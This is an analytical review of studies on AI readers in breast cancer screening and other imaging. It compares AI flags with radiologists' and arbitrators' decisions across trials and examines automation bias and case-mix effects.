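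Counting by case or by lesion makes a large difference for the cancers that people missed. The AI caught 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers at the case level, but 16% and 15% at the lesion level. Some of the difference is due to chance, because the AI drew a box on about 7% of women without cancer. At that rate, it would be expected to flag about 26 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers even if none of those cancers had been visible.

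Luck may not explain all the misplaced boxes, though. Kelly and colleagues found that 88.0% of the interval cancers their AI flagged had a box in the correct breast, while 58.1% had one on the cancer itself. So when the AI missed the exact spot, it still marked the correct breast about 70% of the time. Chance alone would give roughly half, or somewhat more because some women have boxes in both breasts. This may be because one part of the AI assesses all four images together and its findings feed into each box's score. A box could therefore pass the operating point partly because of something elsewhere in the images, and an arbitrator who sees only the box can't know this.

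Even with a misplaced box, clinic staff might find the woman's cancer if they examined the whole breast, but they might clear her if they examined only the marked area. Norwegian data show that recall does not guarantee detection. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women. Clinics found 3,024 cancers among the women recalled. Another 59 interval cancers and 89 next-round cancers appeared in women the clinics had cleared, although some of these may not have existed when the clinics examined the women.

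A dismissed flag is a missed opportunity for the woman wherever the AI placed its box, but the 36 misplaced boxes should not count as correct opinions that the arbitrators failed to recognise. In 48 other women, the AI had marked at least one cancer and the arbitrators still said no. Up to nine more women, whose cancers the experts could not locate, may also belong in this group, so 48 to 57 is a fairer count of how often the AI was right in a way that an arbitrator could have checked.

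### Arbitration between two human readers

Danish screening provides a baseline for arbitration without AI. Kühl and colleagues reported on 7,438 cases in which a third radiologist, usually with at least ten years' experience, saw both readers' decisions and made the final decision. The arbitrators recalled half of the women, and one in ten of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 91.2% of the women who had cancer and cleared 52.5% of those who did not.

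The London centre allows a rough comparison because its arbitrators reviewed every flagged case. The London figures below leave out next-round cancers because the Danish researchers counted only cancers found at screening or within the next two years.

| | Women with cancer recalled | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, two human readers, discordant cases | 91% | 53% |
| London, two human readers, all flagged cases | 87% | about 70% |
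| London, a human reader and the AI, all flagged cases | 84% | about 75% |

The London arbitrators were stricter in both arms, and strictest in the AI arm. The difference between the two London arms is small compared with the difference between countries, which suggests that local habits matter at least as much as the presence of an AI.

The Danish figure of 91.2% also overstates how well the arbitrators did, because it counts every cancer that they recalled and the clinic confirmed, but counts a cancer that they dismissed only if it surfaced within two years. In the London study, new arbitrators reconsidered old cases and dismissed some cancers that the programme had originally found.

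A human reader's flag also carries information about cancer risk, even when it is dismissed. In Norway, consensus discussions dismissed 30,242 examinations, and 117 interval cancers and 277 next-round cancers followed. After adjustment for age and for whether it was a woman's first screen, women whose examinations were dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer and 2.8 times the odds of a next-round cancer, compared with women whom both readers had passed. The absolute risk was still low, with cancer following little more than one in a hundred dismissed examinations. In a small English audit, *Does arbitration work?*, Williams, Deane and colleagues (2021) traced 829 cases that arbitrators had returned to routine screening and found a similar rate, with 11 women having a cancer in the same breast at the next screen.

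The London results suggest that the simulated arbitrator used by Elhakim and colleagues was too accurate on cancers that both human readers had passed. Even so, their simulation predicted little gain, with 6.09 cancers found per 1,000 screens when the AI replaced the first reader and 6.03 with two humans. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* relied on past human decisions and predicted 8.6 cancers per 1,000 in the UK with the AI and 8.8 without it. Relying on past decisions came closer to what the London arbitrators did than counting every flagged cancer as found, although it had looked artificially pessimistic.

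The London arbitrators were new to the AI. People who use it every day may learn which of its flags to take seriously, but they may also get used to dismissing them, since most flags that only the AI raises are false alarms. O'Hare's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports that Fiona Gilbert, who co-authored the study, said the arbitration work would help inform EDITH, a British trial comparing several AI tools at 30 sites. The trial began in November 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

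## Who turns out to be right in live screening

In the London study, the arbitrators' decisions didn't affect anyone's care. Trials in Stockholm and Germany compared AI and human readers in live screening, where the women whom arbitrators recalled had further tests. In both trials, the AI alone flagged about as many of the detected cancers as two radiologists together. But neither trial tested the women whose flags the arbitrators dismissed, and they outnumbered the women who were recalled.

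### The Stockholm trial

ScreenTrustCAD ran at the Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. Its main results are in Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists read each examination, as did AI software from Lunit, the company whose product Kühl and colleagues had tested in Denmark. Neither radiologist saw the other's opinion or the AI's. If either radiologist or the AI flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion between two radiologists, who had not necessarily read it before. The hospital's 11 breast radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience.

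The arbitrators saw more of the AI's output than those in London did. The software outlined each suspicious area and scored both the area and the whole examination.

Every woman had all three readings, so the team could work out what each combination of readers would have led to. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, two radiologists found 250, and all three readers found 269. The team had used past images to set the AI's operating point so that one radiologist and the AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, and in the trial that pair found 4% more.

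Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, then sorted the flags by who had raised them. This analysis covered 54,991 women, 5,489 of whom had at least one flag. The last column of the table shows the number of cancers divided by the total number of flags, including those the arbitrators dismissed.

| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 100 flags |
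|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| Only one radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 28 |
| Total | 5,489 | 1,353 (24.6%) | 235 | 17 | 4.3 |

The recalls add up to 1,353, while the abstract gives a total of 1,348, a difference too small to matter here. The two papers differ by more than that, with 590 more women and 34 more cancers in the 2023 paper. Radiologists had flagged about 500 of those women, a very high share, so the later analysis may have left out women who reported a lump when they came for screening. Leaving them out would make the comparison fairer, since the AI judges only the images.

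Of the 235 cancers, the AI flagged 217, at least one of the two radiologists flagged 216, and a single radiologist flagged about 181 on average. The AI flagged 3,002 women in total, and the two radiologists flagged 3,603 between them. So the AI did as well as the pair and considerably better than one radiologist alone, at least on cancers in women whom the consensus discussion sent to the clinic.

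### Whether arbitrators trusted the AI too little

The arbitrators recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. But among the women they recalled, cancer was about six times as common in those the AI had flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers took this to suggest that radiologists rely less on the AI than on a colleague, so the trial may understate the AI's benefits. Lunit, which makes the software, called this a "trust gap" in its press release *Despite strong performance from AI, fewer recalls from AI-flagged cases* (2025).

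The high PPV is weak evidence for this. Arbitrators recall the most suspicious cases first, so simply recalling fewer women raises the share who have cancer.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, report a German trial of 15,356 women at one screening unit. Two radiologists read each examination, and the AI system Transpara served as third reader. A consensus meeting of two readers and a programme director reviewed every flagged examination with the AI's results in view. The AI alone flagged 861 women (calculated by subtraction). The meeting recalled 149 of them, and 10 had cancer.

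That is 1.2 cancers per 100 flags, close to the 1.0 in Stockholm. But the German arbitrators recalled 17% of these women, compared with 4.6% in Stockholm, and the PPV of recall was 6.7%, compared with 22%. The software and the women differed, so the comparison is loose, but most of the gap in PPV seems to have come from how strict the arbitrators were, not from the quality of the flags. The more lenient German approach also did not obviously find many more cancers, since cancers that only the AI had flagged made up 8.7% of all detected cancers in Germany and 8.1% in Stockholm.

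Comparing a flag raised only by the AI with one raised only by a radiologist is also misleading, because two radiologists have seen nothing suspicious in the first case and only one has in the second. Dembrower and colleagues themselves suggested in 2023 that knowing about two negative opinions nudged the arbitrators towards dismissing the AI's flags.

A better comparison keeps the number of radiologists who flagged the woman the same. If one radiologist had flagged her, a flag from the AI raised the chance of recall from 14.2% to 38.6%. If both had flagged her, the AI's flag raised the chance from 57.2% to 82.6%. The increase is about 25 percentage points in each case, so either the arbitrators were taking the AI's flag into account or they were seeing the same signs for themselves. A second radiologist's flag raised the chance of recall by more, about 43 points.

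The AI's opinion was still much more informative than a second radiologist's. When the AI agreed that a woman should be flagged, the number of cancers per flag was about 20 times as high, whether one or both radiologists had flagged her. When a second radiologist agreed, it was about three times as high. These figures overstate the AI's advantage a little, because the arbitrators recalled more of the women it had flagged and so had more chances to find their cancers. But that raised recalls by a factor of at most 2.7, far less than 20.

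The case that arbitrators trusted the AI too little is strongest for the women it did not flag. Both radiologists flagged 629 of these women. The arbitrators recalled 360 of them, and the clinic found cancer in 9, so the AI was apparently right about the other 351. When women flagged by only one radiologist are included, the clinic found 18 cancers in 623 recalls, or about one in 35. Among the recalled women whom the AI had flagged, one in every three or four had cancer.

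This result does not depend on guesses about untested women, because the clinic examined every woman who was recalled. If the arbitrators had dismissed every flag raised only by human readers, they would have avoided 46% of the recalls and missed 8% of the detected cancers. A screening programme might reasonably reject that rule. But the arbitrators could probably have avoided some of these recalls while missing fewer cancers, for instance by treating a very low AI score as a reason to doubt a borderline finding.

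### What the dismissed flags may hide

Arbitrators in Stockholm dismissed 1,800 flags that only the AI had raised. The trial results so far don't show whether this was too strict, because women had further tests only if the arbitrators recalled them. Dismissing the flags was right if almost none of these women had cancer, but too strict if dozens did. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers acknowledged the recall rate may also have been low because the AI responds to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. In that case, trusting the AI more would mean recalling women because of signs the arbitrators could not see.

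The team planned to follow the women for 23 months and look for interval cancers among the dismissed cases. That period ended in May 2024 for the last women screened, but the results do not appear to have been published.

Earlier studies give a rough idea of what to expect. In Norway, the consensus discussion dismissed some women's flagged examinations, and 1.3% of these women were diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening round. In London, the figure was 3.9% among women for whom arbitrators had overruled the AI. At these rates, the 1,800 women in Stockholm would have between 23 and 70 cancers, compared with the 19 found through the arbitrators' recalls.

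Not all of those would be cancers that the AI had detected. Even among the English women whom neither reader flagged, 0.8% were diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next round. At that rate, about 14 of the 1,800 would be diagnosed even if the AI had flagged them at random. Only diagnoses beyond those 14 would suggest that the AI had detected real signs of cancer, and the arbitrators may not have been able to see those signs.

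Two small studies show how much the answer could vary. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers after tomosynthesis. The AI had given 17 of the earlier screens its highest risk score, and radiologists who knew that a cancer had followed saw at least minimal signs of cancer on 13 of those 17. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers in women with earlier breast surgery or a marker clip left by a biopsy. The AI had marked the right spot in only three. Nine of the 18 were found on MRI scans done because the women were at high risk, so some may never have been visible on a mammogram.

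All 19 cancers in Stockholm that only the AI had flagged were where it had marked them. In London, the AI was overruled on 84 cancers with a known location, and 36 of these were not where it had marked. These figures don't show that Lunit's software, used in Stockholm, places its marks better than Google's, used in London, because the Stockholm figure covers only flags that the arbitrators accepted. They were presumably more likely to accept a flag if they could see something suspicious at the marked spot, so the dismissed flags probably included more misplaced marks.

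Waiting for cancers to appear is a slow and imperfect way to check dismissed flags, since a tumour found two years later may not have existed at the time of the screen. A more sensitive test soon after the screen would give a clearer answer. ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial that reported results in December 2026, took a similar approach with women whose mammograms had been normal. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, explains that MRI finds more tumours than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone, so the researchers used AI to select a smaller group at raised risk of a missed cancer. Among these women, those who had an MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure", according to Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*.

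Although scanning women at high risk differs from checking disputed flags, a programme could scan a random sample of the women whose flags its arbitrators dismiss. It could then estimate how many cancers the arbitrators miss without waiting for the next screening round.

### Which cancers each reader missed

In the German trial, the AI flagged 102 of the 115 cancers detected, the two radiologists together flagged 105, and a single radiologist flagged 88 on average. The AI found 10 that both radiologists had missed, and missed 13 that at least one of them had flagged. The trial reported the type of each of these 23 cancers.

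Nine of the 10 were invasive, and all nine were what Lehnen and colleagues call Luminal-A-like. These tumours have hormone receptors and tend to grow slowly. Finding more of them may save fewer lives than one would expect from the raw count, and some might never have caused harm. The 13 cancers that the AI missed, by contrast, included four triple-negative tumours, which are often aggressive and lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target.

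But the difference may be partly chance, because the trial found only 12 triple-negative cancers. The AI caught 8 and the average radiologist caught 10, a gap too small to support a conclusion about triple-negative cancers in general. In Stockholm, 5 of the 19 cancers that only the AI flagged were past an early stage, meaning they were invasive tumours that were larger than 2 cm or had spread to the lymph nodes.

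Many of the AI's misses in Germany were also near misses. The trial counted only Transpara's top score, 10, as a flag, and eight of the 13 missed cancers scored 9. Another scored 10, but because of something in the other breast, so the researchers rightly counted it as a miss.

Lehnen and colleagues calculated the effect of a different rule, which would have sent masses with a score of 9 to the consensus meeting and dropped examinations that had scored 10 only because of less suspicious calcifications. Under this rule, the AI would have caught 107 of the cancers instead of 102 and flagged 1,759 women instead of 1,223. The researchers designed the rule after seeing the results, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new examinations.

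### A British unit that found no extra cancers

The breast screening unit at Derby and Burton judged the AI in its silent test much less favourably. Its consultant radiologists Shama Puri, Mark Bagnall and Gabriella Erdelyi published the evaluation in *Clinical Radiology* in 2025. The AI alone flagged 1,135 of the 9,547 cases. A group of human readers reviewed all 1,135 and recalled one woman, who turned out not to have cancer. Human readers recalled 139 women whom the AI had not flagged, and eight of them had cancer. AuntMinnieEurope quotes the team's conclusion that the AI was "unreliable and not safe to be used in clinical practice".

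The table shows these results alongside those of the two trials. The German figures for cases flagged only by the AI are the totals for all three readers minus the radiologists' totals.

| | Stockholm | German unit | Derby and Burton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 54,991 | 15,356 | 9,547 |
| Flagged only by the AI | 1,886 (3.4%) | 861 (5.6%) | 1,135 (11.9%) |
| Recalled from this group | 86 (4.6%) | 149 (17%) | 1 (0.1%) |
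| Cancers found in this group | 19 | 10 | 0 |
| Detected cancers that the AI passed | 18 | 13 | 8 |
| Share of the human readers' cancers that the AI also flagged | 92% | 88% | 91% |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that the AI at Derby and Burton flagged 83 of the 91 cancers that human readers had found, about the same share as in the two trials. The eight misses were serious, especially since both readers had flagged seven of them. But this unit stood out because the AI's additional flags led to no additional cancers being detected.

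Chance could account for some of this. A population of this size would yield about three cancers that only the AI had flagged at the Stockholm rate, and about six at the German rate. The probability of finding none is about 1 in 20 if three are expected, and about 1 in 400 if six are expected.

The reviewers' strictness is probably a bigger factor. If they had recalled women at the Stockholm rate, they would have sent about 52 for tests instead of one. They may have been right to reject nearly all the flags, but the only evidence for this is their own judgement of the images, since nobody tested the other 1,134 women. The scoring was also lopsided. The clinic could prove the AI wrong whenever it passed a woman whom people had recalled. When the AI flagged a woman whom people had passed, the clinic could prove it right only if people changed their minds.

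The AI's operating point also mattered. It raised three and a half times as many flags of its own per woman screened as in Stockholm, so any cancers were spread among more flags. According to Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader*, one likely cause was that the AI did not compare the images with earlier ones. The Derby team also worried about how less experienced arbitrators would handle so many flags, and expected unnecessary recalls.

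In Aberdeen, however, the AI flagged an even larger share of women, and the senior readers' reviews did find 11 extra cancers, so a high flag rate does not rule out finding more cancers. The two sites may have differed in the AI product, the reviewers and the women screened, and nothing published so far separates the effects of these differences.

The 2026 systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found a similar spread across six studies, where introducing AI changed the recall rate by anything from a 21% fall to a 13% rise. According to the review, the differences depend on the threshold and on how programmes arbitrate disagreements, "not on the algorithm". Six studies that differed in many ways can hardly rule out a role for the algorithm. But the Stockholm and German results support the point about arbitration, since the same kind of flag led to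 recall nearly four times as often in one place as in the other.

### How skill and case mix change the score

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), a study from Singapore, seems much more favourable to AI. In it, 17 radiologists each read the mammograms of 500 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, at least a month later, with a system called FxMammo, which showed a risk score and a heatmap of suspicious regions. When the AI and a consultant disagreed, the AI was right 55% of the time. It was right in 63% of disagreements with senior residents, who were in their final year of training, and in 67% of those with junior residents.

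These disagreements appear to have remained after the readers saw the AI's opinion. The published counts match the readers' accuracy in the session with AI, but not in the session without it. The counts imply that the AI flagged 199 of the 250 cancers and 23 of the 250 women without cancer.

In the same counts, consultants and junior residents both rejected nearly nine in ten of the AI's false flags, but consultants agreed with 80% of its correct flags and junior residents with only 72%. The consultants' extra skill therefore lay in accepting correct flags, presumably because they were better able to see the cancer that the AI had marked.

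The 55% figure depends heavily on the mix of cases, because half of the women in the test had cancer, compared with about one in a hundred in screening. The table shows how often the AI would be right if it and the readers kept the same accuracy but only 8 women in every 1,000 had cancer.

| Readers | Disagreements in the study | AI right in the study | AI right if 8 in 1,000 women had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
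| Consultants | 319 | 55% | 19% |
| Senior residents | 380 | 63% | 23% |
| Junior residents | 838 | 67% | 25% |

Among 10,000 women screened, disagreements between the AI and a consultant would include about 780 false alarms from the AI and only about 13 cancers that the AI alone had flagged. Most of the disagreements in which the AI was right, about 170, would involve cancer-free women whom the consultant had wrongly flagged. The true figures in screening would differ, partly because nearly a third of the cancer-free women in the study had benign or uncertain findings that could trigger a false alarm. The study also left out interval cancers, where an AI might help more. But the calculation shows that a statement such as "the AI was right in most disagreements" is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the women had cancer.

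Case mix can also change how radiologists read examinations. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared readings of the same 758 examinations in two settings. Radiologists had flagged 34% of them during ordinary screening, while other radiologists flagged 59% in a test set where half of the women had cancer. Sensitivity rose from 64% to 84%, and specificity fell from 96% to 67%. The AI, with an operating point set for ordinary screening, had a specificity of 96% and a sensitivity of 69%, so it caught slightly more of these cancers than radiologists had in practice but considerably fewer than they did in the test.

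### When the adjudicator's opinion is the reference standard

The most one-sided result comes from chest CT. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026) compared an AI tool with radiologists' reports on 650 scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The tool detects and measures lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. Its output differed from the report on 546 scans. A chest radiologist with 21 years' experience reviewed the differences and sided with the original report in all but two.

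The study counted any difference in the number, size, type or location of nodules, so the AI's 544 errors are not equivalent to 544 wrong calls about cancer by a mammography AI. In 206 of the 546 scans, the differences would not have affected the patient's care. In the other 340, they could have mattered, for example because the AI had missed a nodule that needed follow-up, which is good reason to check this tool's output.

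The adjudication is an imperfect measure of who was right, though, because the radiologists who wrote the reports had already seen the AI's output. Where it convinced them, they would have put it in the report, leaving no difference to review. The adjudicator therefore saw mainly AI opinions that a radiologist had already rejected, which biased the comparison against the AI. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that access to the output could have made the AI and the reports seem to agree more than they really did.

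The adjudicator also knew which opinion came from the AI and which from a colleague. The study used the adjudicator's decision as the reference standard, with no biopsy or later scan to show whether it was correct. If the adjudicator and the reporting radiologists made the same mistake and the AI did not, the study would have counted the AI as wrong. A stronger design would hide the source of each opinion and check at least some decisions against what later happened to the patients.

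## How readers treat an opinion that comes from AI

A person reviewing an AI's opinion can accept it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, uses the term automation bias for over-reliance on automated systems and algorithmic aversion for the tendency to reject their output. Reducing one error often increases the other, so measuring only one does not show how well people judge the AI.

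### The Strasbourg experiment

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared how radiologists treat opinions from an AI and from a colleague. It used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system, Breast-SlimView, each marked suspicious areas as first readers. Four other radiologists then read all 220 examinations as second readers. They saw the first reader's marks and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. There was no arbitration, so the second reader's decision was final.

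For each examination, the second reader was randomly assigned to see marks from either the AI or one of the five radiologists and, separately, to be told the source or not. All marks were plain boxes, so their style did not reveal the source. Beforehand, the second readers received a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI.

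The team set the AI's operating point to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms than they did. The results count each breast separately, and accuracy is the share of breasts judged correctly:

| | AI as first reader | Radiologist as first reader |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
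| First reader's accuracy | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 80.8% as the AI's own accuracy, but that is the figure after the second reading.

When the AI read first, final accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower than when a radiologist did. The AI's initial opinions were 10.5 points less accurate than the radiologists', but second readers improved accuracy by 6.8 points when reviewing the AI's opinions and by 0.5 points when reviewing their colleagues'.

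Sossavi and colleagues separate these results into two effects. The total effect is the change in the final decision when an AI replaces the human first reader. The odds of a correct final decision were a quarter lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.75). The direct effect compares second readers' final decisions after an AI opinion and after a human one, in cases where the two opinions were equally right or equally wrong. In this comparison, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the opinion came from the AI. For example, if second readers corrected half of their colleagues' mistakes, an odds ratio of 2.14 would mean that they corrected 68% of the AI's. The two effects can go in opposite directions because second readers were better at correcting the AI's mistakes but had many more of them to correct.

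The direct effect may have arisen because the AI's mistakes were easier to spot, so it does not show that radiologists are more critical of an opinion because it comes from an AI. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large benign calcifications, which a radiologist would presumably seldom flag, but only 21% of its false alarms on benign masses.

The exact sizes of these effects are also uncertain because the published counts are not fully consistent with each other. They imply that the first readers had an overall specificity of 72%, about the same as the AI's, even though radiologists with an average specificity of 84.5% did half of the first readings.

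The second readers also dismissed 13 flags on breasts with cancer, all of them from the AI. They dismissed about 8% of the AI's correct flags and apparently none of their colleagues'. Most of these cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. If the second readers had kept all 13 flags, final sensitivity with the AI as first reader would have been about 92%, slightly higher than with a radiologist.

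Even so, the second readers could often tell correct flags from false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, they kept 303 of 316 correct flags but only 201 of 394 false alarms. The London arbitrators had made this distinction only for cancers found at the original screen, and all the cancers in the Strasbourg set were found that way.

### What disclosing the source changed

The random disclosure of the source is a better test of the AI label's effect, because readers saw a similar mix of opinions whether or not they knew the source. Second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and in 13.6% when they did not. These figures match 84 and 60 corrections out of 440 readings each, so they appear to be shares of all readings, not just those in which the first reader was wrong.

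The abstract attributes the increase to knowing that the first reader was an AI, while the results section attributes it to knowing whether the first reader was human or AI. The published analysis does not test whether the benefit of disclosure differed between human and AI first readers.

Second readers dismissed 13 cancers, seven when they knew the opinion came from AI and six when they did not, so distrust of the AI label is unlikely to be the main explanation. They probably found the marked areas unconvincing. The similar numbers also suggest that disclosure improved the readers' judgement rather than only making them more sceptical, although 13 cases are too few to rule out that it led them to dismiss more cancers.

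The one-page summary may have made the label useful, because a reader who knows an AI's typical mistakes can look for them. A label may matter less without that knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under either label.

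More extensive training does not remove the problem either. Sánchez also reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult unmodified suggestions from a language model, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the course helped.

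### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known evidence of automation bias in mammography comes from a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the findings are, and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. For the next 40, the researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

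| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap reflects the benefit of good suggestions. Choosing the exact category is also a stricter test than deciding whether to recall a woman.

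Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared reading with and without a real AI product made by Lunit. Ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 examinations unaided and again six weeks later with the AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI but only two did with it, although the AI had drawn three marks. Two of the marks had suspicion scores of 35%, and the third had 10%. These low scores may have reassured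 the readers, which would mean that readers can treat a weak flag as evidence against cancer.

The team also tracked the readers' eyes. The readers made 0.44 fixations per second on cancers the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 when unaided. They seem to have searched slightly less, but a 6% drop is too small to explain much of the lost sensitivity. They may have looked at the cancers and judged them harmless.

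Results look better when the AI is right more often. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 screening radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara. According to Hall (2025), their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ, and they spent longer looking at areas that contained lesions when they read with Transpara. This is consistent with the result from the NHS readers, because an AI that usually marks cancers correctly can help on most cases and still make readers worse on the few that it misses.

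Such misses could become more common without anyone noticing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warned that experienced readers who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommended that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

### Over-reliance in pathology

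Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, measured both errors in the diagnosis of throat biopsies. Eight French pathologists each classified 115 slides as normal, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal tissue that can turn into cancer), or invasive cancer. They classified each slide once with an AI and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The AI showed its diagnosis, a heatmap and a confidence score labelled high or low. Two other experts had set the reference diagnoses.

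Overall, the pathologists' sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% without the AI to 88.8% with it. Across the 312 readings of cancer slides, that means they missed cancer about 54 times without the AI and 35 times with it.

The AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35 misses. The same pathologist had diagnosed the cancer correctly without the AI in only five of the 19. These five are the clearest cases of over-reliance, and they make up less than 2% of the cancer readings. In the other 14, the pathologist missed the cancer with and without the AI, so its advice probably made little difference.

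Rejecting correct advice seems to have been the more common problem. In 15 of the misses, the AI correctly diagnosed cancer, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist chose high-grade dysplasia. This mistake is less dangerous than calling a cancer normal, but it was three times as common as clear over-reliance.

The AI's confidence score could have prevented some of the over-reliance. All 19 misses in which the AI was also wrong came from six slides, and its confidence was low on all six. A recently certified pathologist and one who did not specialise in head and neck disease still accepted the AI's diagnoses of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. A specialist rejected one of these diagnoses and chose high-grade dysplasia, which was also wrong but closer to the correct diagnosis.

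Warren and colleagues suggested showing arbitrators a confidence value for each of the AI's boxes. The French results suggest that a number may not be enough for readers who lack the expertise to act on it. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up alert for low-confidence diagnoses but did not test one.

Other experiments also found that less experienced readers rely more on AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

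*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. It found an automation bias rate of 7%, counting cases in which an expert gave up a correct estimate for the AI's incorrect one. Time pressure did not make these cases more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience depended less on the AI.

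### How test sets change readers' behaviour

Most of these experiments included far more cancers, or far more AI mistakes, than readers see at work. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the experiments show wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so in routine screening. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and for 28 of 60 in the one by Taib and colleagues, and none of the decisions affected a patient.

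Readers also flag more examinations when cancers are common, even without AI. The Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found that readers flagged 59% of examinations in a test set, compared with 34% in ordinary screening. Half of the women in the test set had cancer. The test readers weren't told this, but they probably noticed that cancers were common and began to flag more readily. Some of the gap may have come from differences between the two groups of readers, or from the biopsy histories and reported symptoms that only the original screening readers could see.

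Six weeks later, the same test readers repeated the exercise with an AI whose operating point suited ordinary screening. They flagged 46% of the examinations, about halfway back to the original rate. After consensus discussion, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

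The study distinguishes two kinds of automation bias. In the first, readers shift towards the AI's operating point, so misses and false alarms change in opposite directions. In the second, readers follow bad suggestions, so misses and false alarms both increase. The Swedish results mainly fit the first kind. When individual readers changed their opinion with the AI, they switched from flagging an examination to passing it 168 times and the other way six times. Nearly all of the 168 were borderline findings, and 57 of them were cancers.

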